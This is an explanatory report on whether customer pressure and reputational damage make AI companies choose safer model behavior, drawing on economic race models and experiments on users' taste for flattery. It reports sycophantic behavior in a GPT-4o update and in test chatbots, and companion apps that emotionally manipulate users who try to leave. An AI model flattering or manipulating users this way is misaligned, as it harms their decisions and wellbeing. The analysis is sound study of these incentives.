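# Whether market competition and reputational damage discipline AI companies' choices about model behavior

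## How customers and bad publicity could hold an AI company to account

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sell access to them. A model's behavior depends heavily on its developer's decisions. The developer decides which answers to reward in training, what standing instructions to write, which filters to add, how to test the result, and when to release or withdraw the model. Each of these decisions is a *model-behavior choice*.

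*Market discipline* is the pressure on a company that comes from losing business, or expecting to lose it, because of its conduct. Customers who dislike how a model behaves can switch to a rival, and bad publicity can put off potential customers. A *reputational penalty* is the loss a company suffers because others trust it less, not counting fines, damages and repair costs. Some people in the industry expect market discipline to keep companies' choices about model behavior reasonably safe. Others expect it to have little effect or to encourage less safe choices.

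For example, a developer might train its model to refuse to help anyone make a virus more contagious. Hardly any customers want that help, so almost the only ones who notice the rule are biology students whose innocent questions it blocks by mistake. Most of the people the rule protects have never been customers.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favored agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users, seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers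 said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

Customers can't immediately see when a company has shortened its safety tests. OpenAI allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 but gave testers only days with o3, a later model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which drew on a Financial Times report. The newspaper's sources attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called it reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

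### The chain of conditions

For bad behavior to cost a company enough that it changes course, quite a lot has to go right:

1. Somebody has to notice the behavior.
2. They have to trace it to the company responsible. A *downstream firm*, meaning a business that builds its product on another company's model, often stands in between, and its customers may not know whose model they are using.
3. The people who dislike the behavior have to be people whose business matters to the company.
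4. Those people need to be able to leave. A *switching cost* is what a customer loses in money, time, stored data or habit by changing provider. *Multi-homing*, using several providers at once, makes leaving easier, since the customer already has an account with the rival.
5. The loss has to outweigh whatever the company gains from the behavior, such as longer sessions or an earlier release.
6. The company has to fix the behavior and not only its appearance. Patching the one embarrassing prompt that went viral is cheaper than retraining the model.

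If each of the six conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation slightly understates market discipline, because a company that foresees trouble may behave well before any customers leave. But that foresight depends on the same conditions, since a company has no commercial reason to fear a reaction to something that nobody will find out about.

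The flattering update met most of the conditions within days. Users noticed it and knew whose product it was, and OpenAI restored the earlier version of the model. That was a real fix, though also one of the easiest to make. The shortened test failed the first condition, because people chatting with o3 couldn't tell whether its testers had six days or six months. Outsiders learned of it because people involved in the testing talked to a newspaper.

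A *visible failure* is bad model behavior that an ordinary user can notice and show to others. A *hidden failure* is bad behavior or neglected safety work that only testing, inside access or time reveals. A hidden failure can become visible, usually through a leak, an outside test or an accident, but an accident reveals it only after the harm is done.

### What a buyer can judge

Economists have long classified goods by how well buyers can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may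 be unable to judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

A chatbot has search, experience and credence qualities. A customer can read the subscription price before paying, and learns within a week whether the tone grates or the code runs. How carefully the developer tested the model for help with weapons is a credence quality, because customers can't judge it even after using the product. Factual accuracy falls between experience and credence, because a user who knows the subject will catch a mistake, while one who asked because they did not know will probably miss it. Flattery can also be hard to detect. Someone whose model praises a bad business plan may not discover the error until a year later, or may blame the economy when the business fails.

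Customers can find it hard to check even their bills. Providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that they have a significant financial incentive to exploit customers who cannot verify what they are paying for. The paper raises the same concern about a growing number of smaller providers, which have less reputation to lose.

Sellers seem to treat buyers differently depending on what the buyers can judge. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to receive one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The review also shows that a market can deter this sort of fraud on its own if three fairly demanding conditions hold. Customers must be alike. Buying diagnosis and repair together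 must be so much cheaper than buying them separately that the customer in effect commits to one expert. And either the customer must be able to verify what the expert provided, or the expert must be liable for providing too little.

This applies only loosely to AI, because a model developer does not diagnose each customer separately. The last condition carries over best, but it seems only weakly met, since customers usually cannot verify safety work and liability is uncertain. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), courts are unlikely under present rules to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it would be so hard to establish who caused what.

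Sometimes neither customers nor the developer know how safe an AI system is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that neural networks are hard to interpret and that nobody can test them on every possible input, so an overconfident company may underinvest in safety without meaning to. Customers can reasonably judge products such as vacuum cleaners by waiting to see which ones fail, but this is a poor approach when a single failure could be irreversible.

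### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a declining product or organisation into *exit*, which is leaving, and *voice*, which is complaining in the hope of getting the problem fixed. A company learns from exit that something is wrong, and can also learn from voice what the problem is. It listens more closely to customers who could easily leave, but those customers are also less likely to bother complaining.

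Exit can even make things worse. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools. The state school loses the people best able to explain what went wrong, and the parents who stay put less pressure on it. Something similar could happen to an AI company if its most safety-minded customers left first.

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of Hirschman's account on tweets sent to large American airlines. Customers tweeted more when quality fell, and the paper's theory predicts more voice, meaning complaints to the company, in concentrated markets. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, so by that reasoning their customers should complain a lot. Posting a screenshot of a chatbot saying something appalling also takes very little effort. The thumbs-down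 button is another form of voice, but relying on it can backfire, since user ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic in the GPT-4o update.

Several groups can use exit or voice against an AI company, and they differ in what they know.

Consumers are numerous and vocal, but they mostly notice obvious failures. Businesses buy in bulk and can test a model before committing to it. A firm that builds a product on the model also puts its own name on that product, so it has a reason to care about failures its customers would notice. When governments buy AI, the people at risk may not be the buyers. Askell and colleagues observe that biased software for pre-trial risk assessment is more likely to harm the accused than the authorities who bought it.

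Investors can, in principle, sell their shares. *Exit strategies*, published in strategy+business, explains that index fund managers cannot, because they have to hold whatever is in the index, so they can only raise their concerns with the company. It is also unclear whether investors want to press for safety. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, reports that spending on responsible AI often brings no matching return, even from investors who say they value it.

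Staff can see failures that are hidden from outsiders. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend), left the company in 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. When someone like Leike leaves, the company loses scarce skill, and outsiders learn something they could not have learned from the product. The company also loses an internal critic, as a declining school does in Hirschman's example when the parents who care most about quality move their children elsewhere.

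### The case for and the case against

The argument for market discipline comes from ordinary product safety. If customers know roughly how safe each product is and prefer safer ones, they will pay less for dangerous products or refuse to buy them, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years has good reason to protect its reputation. Askell and colleagues describe this as the accepted view in law and economics and then discuss its limits. They add that the people who make up AI companies care what their products do, so treating the companies as pure profit-seekers gives something like a worst case.

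The argument is stronger for business customers, because a bank or a hospital that puts a chatbot in front of the public has much to lose if it is unreliable. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's safety emphasis with helping it win large corporate customers. That effect is hard to separate from the quality of the product, and "safe" in a corporate purchasing department may mostly mean that the model does not leak data or make things up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers some theoretical support with a formal model in which competition among downstream firms generally raises their safety spending, although the company supplying the AI model may still spend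 too little.

Critics reply that the case for market discipline depends on buyers having information they lack. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* compares the situation to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer less for all of them and sellers of good cars get no reward. If every developer advertises responsibility in the same words, the careful one gets no return on the money it spent on being careful. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described Anthropic's safety reputation as a marketing "veneer" in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

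Better information would not help where harmful behavior leads customers to use a product more. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and coauthors studied companion apps, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and found that many responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation. Users stayed longer and wrote more, in some cases increasing their activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A company that judges its product by engagement would count this as a success, even though longer sessions do not prove that users were glad they stayed or that they will renew a subscription.

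The harm may also fall on people who aren't customers. *Customer harm* is harm to the people who use or pay for the product, while *third-party harm* is harm to people who are neither customers of the company nor investors in it. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing scam letters, the customer gets what he wanted, and the victim can't penalize the company by cancelling a subscription. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Studies of share prices suggest that companies suffer smaller reputational penalties for harming third parties than for harming customers. A bad enough disaster would hurt every AI company's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats that as a collective action problem, because each company would bear only part of the damage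 its own carelessness caused.

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. If every company reasons this way, the result is a *race to the bottom*, in which each cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds in a formal model that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts resources toward speed. Askell and colleagues say their version of the argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which it does not always do. They also ask why drug companies, which value speed too, have not raced to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces together have made drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. That counts against the idea that customers alone could hold AI companies to account.

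### Safety for the buyer and safety for the world

Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "competition" for two different things, as in an exchange between Allan Dafoe and a reader. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours. In an essay hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he wrote that a high-stakes race for advanced AI makes everyone in it more willing to cut corners on safety. The reader objected that competition often does the opposite, since makers of cars and baby products advertise safety and charge extra for it. The reader thought competition degrades AI safety only because unsafe AI harms third parties.

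Dafoe answered that the essay meant safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, not for the consumer choosing a product. Where safety helps a company win customers, competition will lead the company to provide it. Dafoe suggested using the word "safety" only for the parts that do not contribute to performance, which a company under pressure has a reason to neglect.

Protecting customers can also protect other people. Drivers want working brakes for their own safety, and pedestrians benefit too. But buyers do not always want safety even for themselves. One participant in the exchange cited a report that only 2 percent of Ford's customers bought seat belts when the company offered them as a $27 option. Dafoe also thought the problem went beyond harm to third parties. Racing can reduce safety even when only the racers are in danger, because a company in a close contest may rationally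 run a greater risk of ruining itself to keep up.

The rule against helping with a contagious virus almost entirely protects the world rather than the buyer, so a customer's wish for a good product gives the developer little reason to maintain it. Avoiding flattery protects the buyer, but buyers can prefer to be flattered in the moment. Safety tests can protect either group. A law firm benefits when the model it pays for is tested for invented legal citations, while testing whether a model would help a stranger build a biological weapon protects mostly people who will never be customers.

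## What economic models predict about competition and safety

Economists have a standard account of why a company might maintain product quality that buyers can't check in advance. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set it out in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), and Carl Shapiro developed it in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

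Suppose buyers learn how good a product is only after they have paid for it. A seller could charge them for a good product and deliver a worse one, but it would then lose their business. That loss deters the seller only if it earns more than its costs on their purchases. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers who want quality must therefore pay a premium for it. The premium acts like a deposit that the seller forfeits by cheating.

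Klein and Leffler argued that sellers compete by spending money on things such as advertising and expensive shopfronts, which lose their value if the seller loses its reputation, rather than by cutting prices until the premium disappears. In Shapiro's version, a new company sells good products at a loss until buyers trust it, and the later premium repays that loss. The premium has to be larger if buyers are slow to notice a fall in quality, because the company can cheat for longer before they leave.

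### When a reputation is worth protecting

A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. A company keeps up its standards if

d × q × V ≥ s

Here d is the chance of exposure, q is the share of customers who would then leave, V is the future profit the company would lose if every customer left, and s is what it saves by cutting corners. The left side is the company's expected loss from exposure.

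A hypothetical company has $2 billion of future profit at stake and could save $40 million by shortening its safety tests. If 5% of its customers would leave after a failure was exposed, that failure would cost it $100 million. The table shows how the company's decision changes with the kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | d | q | Expected loss | Saving | Does it cut corners? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
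| Probably stays hidden, harms customers | 30% | 5% | $30 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Probably comes out, harms customers | 90% | 5% | $90 million | $40 million | No |
| Probably comes out, harms outsiders | 90% | 1% | $18 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Probably comes out, harms customers, and delay costs market position | 90% | 5% | $90 million | $100 million | Yes |

With 5% of customers ready to leave, caution pays once the chance of exposure reaches 40%. When the harm falls on outsiders, even a failure that was certain to come out would cost the company only $20 million, half of what it saves by cutting corners. The last row adds $60 million in lost market position if the company releases its model late. In that case, cutting corners pays even though the victims are the company's own customers and will very probably find out.

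More rivals would change several of these numbers at once. Customers could leave more easily, which raises q. But profit margins would shrink, which lowers V, and a late release would cost more, which raises s. If a new rival doubled q to 10% and halved V to $1 billion, the expected loss would stay the same. So we can't tell from the formula whether competition makes AI safer without specifying how these quantities change together. Three formal models from 2026 do this, each for a different part of the industry.

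### Firms that build on someone else's model

Tsoy models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing downstream firms. The running example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves each agency money, but now and then it gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. They act in this order:

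1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do for itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers, each choosing how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b/N^β is the cost of accidents, which falls as the effective amount of safety training data, N, rises. Here b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. The agency's own data counts in full because it suits its business, while the provider's data counts for less because it is more general. So N = k + n^ρ, where k is the agency's data, n is the provider's, and ρ is between 0 and 1.

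Each agency aims for a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. If the provider does more, the agency does less, so total safety stays the same until the provider alone passes the target.

The agencies' target is higher than the one that would maximize the whole industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry gains nothing from their move. If five agencies sell fairly similar trips (0.8 on the model's similarity scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in accident costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry.

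The agencies may still spend less on safety than the public would want, because the industry benchmark counts only profit, and even Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Spending per agency doesn't keep rising as more agencies enter, because each one sells less and so gains less from every improvement. With the same similarity of 0.8, going from two agencies to five reduces each agency's gain from a given cut in accident costs by more than a third.

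The provider has a different problem. It can't get back what it spent on safety data by the time it negotiates its fee, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Suppose the two sides split the gains from their deal equally, the provider charges a flat subscription, ρ is one half, and the agencies still do some training themselves. The formulas then imply that the provider buys only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize industry profit. If it charges by the token instead, the share falls to about an eighth in the market with five agencies, because a higher fee per token also reduces the agencies' sales and leaves less to split. The agencies would gain collectively from paying the provider to do more, but they don't do so because each bargains separately.

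In Tsoy's main model, an accident does not directly damage the provider's reputation. Tsoy reasons that the provider is hard to hold responsible because it doesn't fully control how downstream firms train and deploy its model. The provider cares about safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model. An extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and focuses on errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Because the main model has only one provider, its finding about competition applies to the firms that deploy AI. It doesn't cover competition between providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

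### Two developers deciding when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models competition between two developers over two periods. Each developer has a technology that may be unsafe, and in the first period each decides whether to release it or spend the period testing it.

When a developer releases a technology, everyone learns whether it is safe. If it is, a developer with the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period. If it isn't, a disaster follows, and the developer withdraws the product and pays a liability L, which may be less than the damage to society. Testing causes no harm but can miss a flaw. In the second period, a developer that waited decides whether to release based on its own test results and anything it learned from its rival's release.

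The results depend heavily on two further assumptions, the first of which is a first-mover advantage. A developer that releases a safe product one period before its rival keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after the rival enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Data from users can improve a model, which attracts more users. A developer with better in-house models can use them to build the next one faster. And an assistant that has learned a customer's habits is inconvenient to replace.

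The other assumption is that the two technologies tend to have the same flaws, because developers build them in similar ways. The correlation ρ (not Tsoy's ρ) runs from 0, for unrelated flaws, to 1, for identical ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how a race can start. Suppose a technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, L equals 1, and testing is perfect, so a developer that waits will learn whether the technology is safe. Releasing in the first period then earns 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 on average. The two developers together make the most money if both wait.

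But each developer also expects to gain later from having been first. When the two periods count equally, that gain is (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½), where λ is the chance that a technology is unsafe.

- If the early developer keeps 60% of the market and the flaws are unrelated, the gain is only 0.02, and both developers wait.
- If it keeps 80%, the gain rises to 0.06. That is still less than the 0.10 a developer would lose by releasing alone. But if both release, they split the market and the expected loss, which comes to 0.05 each. So each waits if it expects the other to wait, and releases if it expects the other to release.
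- If it keeps 80% and the flaws are identical, the gain is 0.135. Each developer now releases early whatever the other does.

Choi and colleagues call the second case a race driven by "fear of missing out". In the second and third cases, the two developers can end up worse off than if they had both waited, even without counting the damage to society.

Developers can also wait too long to release. If two developers' technologies have the same flaws and their own tests are poor, each can best test its product by letting the other release first. Both would rather the other took the risk, so they may release fewer products early than would maximize their joint profit.

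Which mistake is more likely depends on the danger. If L is 1 and the two periods are weighted equally, a race occurs only when the chance that the technology is unsafe is between one half and two thirds, excluding races sustained only by fear of missing out. Above roughly 73%, neither developer releases early, and waiting is also best for them jointly. These results assume that a developer pays a full period's monopoly profit when its product causes a disaster. If it paid a quarter of that, a developer that ignored the future would expect to profit from a release unless the chance of disaster exceeded 80%.

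In the model, if consumers gain as much from a safe product as the developer does, the developer should pay for half of the damage from an unsafe one, since it receives half of the benefit. This liability rule gives a monopolist the right incentives, but it does not stop two competitors from releasing too early, because each still wants to get ahead of the other.

Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm. That assumption fits OpenAI's flattering update but not a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) the developer has published, since nobody can recall all the copies.

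### Flaws that every rival shares

Correlated flaws encourage early release because a developer benefits from being first only if a rival follows it into the market. When flaws are unrelated, there is a fair chance that the rival's technology will fail, leaving a developer with safe technology alone in the market even if it arrives late. This cannot happen when flaws are identical, because the rival's technology is then safe whenever the developer's is.

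Shared flaws also weaken the threat of customers leaving. If each of two technologies has a 55% chance of failure and their flaws are unrelated, exactly one is safe about half the time, and unhappy customers can move to it. At a correlation of 0.8, this happens about one time in ten, and with identical flaws, customers never have a safer alternative. Shared flaws therefore lower q in the reputation formula. A law firm that drops a chatbot for inventing citations gains little if the rival chatbot invents just as many.

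Choi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most leading language systems were adapted from a few underlying models. A customer who leaves one downstream firm for another may therefore get the same model under a different brand, which could be a serious problem for market discipline in AI.

When every developer's models share a flaw, the first developer to fix it could win customers from all the others. But customers have to notice the improvement and want it. They would notice and want fewer invented citations, but probably not better safeguards against biological weapons.

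### Racing for a prize and sharing the danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, presents the third model, a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the firms as choosing once, without being able to adjust later.

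When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift toward speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes catastrophe more likely. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains this seemingly irrational behavior: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

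Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms have equal chances of winning a prize worth 12, and that the race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster in which each loses 100. Each firm's expected payoff from racing is 6 − 10 = −4, so both would prefer that nobody raced. But if one drops out and the other continues with the same 10% risk, the firm that dropped out has an expected payoff of −10, so it would do better to keep racing.

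A worse disaster would not make dropping out the better choice. If the harm is 200, racing is worth −14 and dropping out is worth −20, so racing is still better by 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result formally. Each player faces the same expected harm from the disaster whether it races or drops out, so a larger disaster only increases the range of cases in which players race at an expected loss. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability could still deter an unsafe release, presumably because only the firm responsible would have to pay.

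In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School summary, firms in a small industry may put some of their extra resources into safety. If so, restricting access to computing power could make a race between a few firms more dangerous.

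Economists disagree about whether more competitors mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push an activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that extra labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every lab instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, each may do less research as others join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. An argument for merging AI companies on safety grounds therefore needs evidence about how danger adds up across companies, which these models assume rather than provide.

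### Whether one cautious company slows the others

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed causes its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A company under competition could therefore choose caution without losing as much ground as it feared.

Gan's results are less encouraging. In the model, three labs each devote a constant share of their computing power to making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals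 also slow down, but by less, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the incentives work but aren't forecasts. They are still useful for comparing kinds of commitment. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, while leaving it free to race, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. For similar reasons, Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

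In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch and respond to each other, choosing their speed at every moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each has too much to lose. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

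In this model a greater danger does deter racing, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* it doesn't. The main reason seems to be that a firm here can reduce the danger more by holding back. In the earlier example, two firms compete for a prize of 12 and a disaster costs 100. If one firm dropping out cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, dropping out is worth −2 and racing is still worth −4, so the firm drops out. If the disaster costs 200, dropping out is worth −4 and racing −14, so the firm has a stronger reason to drop out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader's progress determines the risk, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer. A firm with several rivals close behind it can't reduce the risk much by pausing alone.

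Restraint also gets harder when firms can't see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm learns of its rival's internal progress. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Customers can't see unreleased models either, so secrecy weakens the pressure that both rivals and customers might put on a developer to hold back.

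### Why the models reach different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who bears the harm from an accident. In Tsoy's model, the travel agency that deployed the chatbot bears the cost, so it has a direct financial reason to prevent accidents. In Choi and colleagues' model, the developer pays L, but the harm to society may be far greater. In the AGI race model, a catastrophe harms everyone, including firms that were careful. Tsoy's result therefore has little bearing on an AI model that helps a stranger make a virus more contagious, because that harm would not add to any agency's costs.

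How much reputation disciplines a company also depends on whether the failure is ordinary or catastrophic. A travel agency that serves its customers badly may lose some of them the next year, but it can learn from its mistakes. A reputation is worth protecting only if the company and its customers will still be doing business after the failure, and a disaster that ended the industry would end that business whatever the company's reputation. A developer that expects the AI race to produce one permanent winner also has less reason to worry about what its customers will think afterwards.

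The models also differ in how much being first is worth. In Tsoy's model it is worth nothing, because the downstream firms all enter together and Tsoy assumes that AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out. In Choi and colleagues' model with perfect testing, the race disappears if the early developer keeps only half the market once its rival arrives. In the AGI race, the first developer wins an enormous prize.

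Gan tries to estimate how much of the racing comes from the contest to be first and how much from labs not bearing all the harm they cause. If catastrophe is 75% likely at full speed, the contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. If it is 25% likely, the contest accounts for 44%. However, Gan doesn't measure the strength of the contest. The model assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and Gan sets the contest's strength at whatever level would make them do so. The percentages therefore apply only if the contest is really that strong. The model also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it can't show whether customers would slow the race.

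None of these models measures the first-mover advantage in real AI markets, and laboratory races between human players can test only how people respond to a prize the experimenter has chosen. Choi and colleagues acknowledge some doubt about the size of the advantage. They cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data gives a company less of a lead when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving the model much. Multi-homing, in which customers use several providers at once, should also reduce the advantage, because a developer that releases late can still win customers' business and one whose product fails can lose it quickly.

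## Experiments on what users reward and how competitors behave

The economic models assume that customers dislike a failure once they discover it. That assumption is doubtful for flattery, which people may enjoy even when it comes with bad advice. If they do, a company that follows its customers' wishes will make its AI models worse.

### Whether users prefer a model that flatters them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models sided with people who asked for advice. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

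The researchers then tested how people react to such answers. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to approve or disapprove.

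The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
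| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People rated approving replies more highly and were more inclined to seek them again, though these replies made them less willing to apologize. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

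The researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a flattering chatbot to a harshly critical one, but developers more often choose between a flattering model and a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also only said how likely they were to return, and each saw just one kind of reply.

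In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each had short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Participants who picked the chatbot that questioned their views were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

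The preference for flattery seems to last. In another of the team's experiments, 1,364 people spent three weeks either without a chatbot or talking to one of the three every other day. Those with the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt better afterwards. They also felt more understood, and this advantage grew over the three weeks. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. Hardly anyone would trace a change that small to a chatbot, so the company is unlikely to lose customers over it.

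Flattery also looks less harmful when compared with a neutral chatbot than it did in the *Science* experiments. In a separate test of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect Cheng's team measured may therefore have come from the scolding, which could have pushed people toward apologizing.

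The main evidence that users don't want ever more flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, what to predict about the stock market, or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points.

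Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again for a later decision, although the evidence for that is weaker (p < 0.10). This measure of willingness is better than a survey question about returning, because participants had an incentive to answer truthfully.

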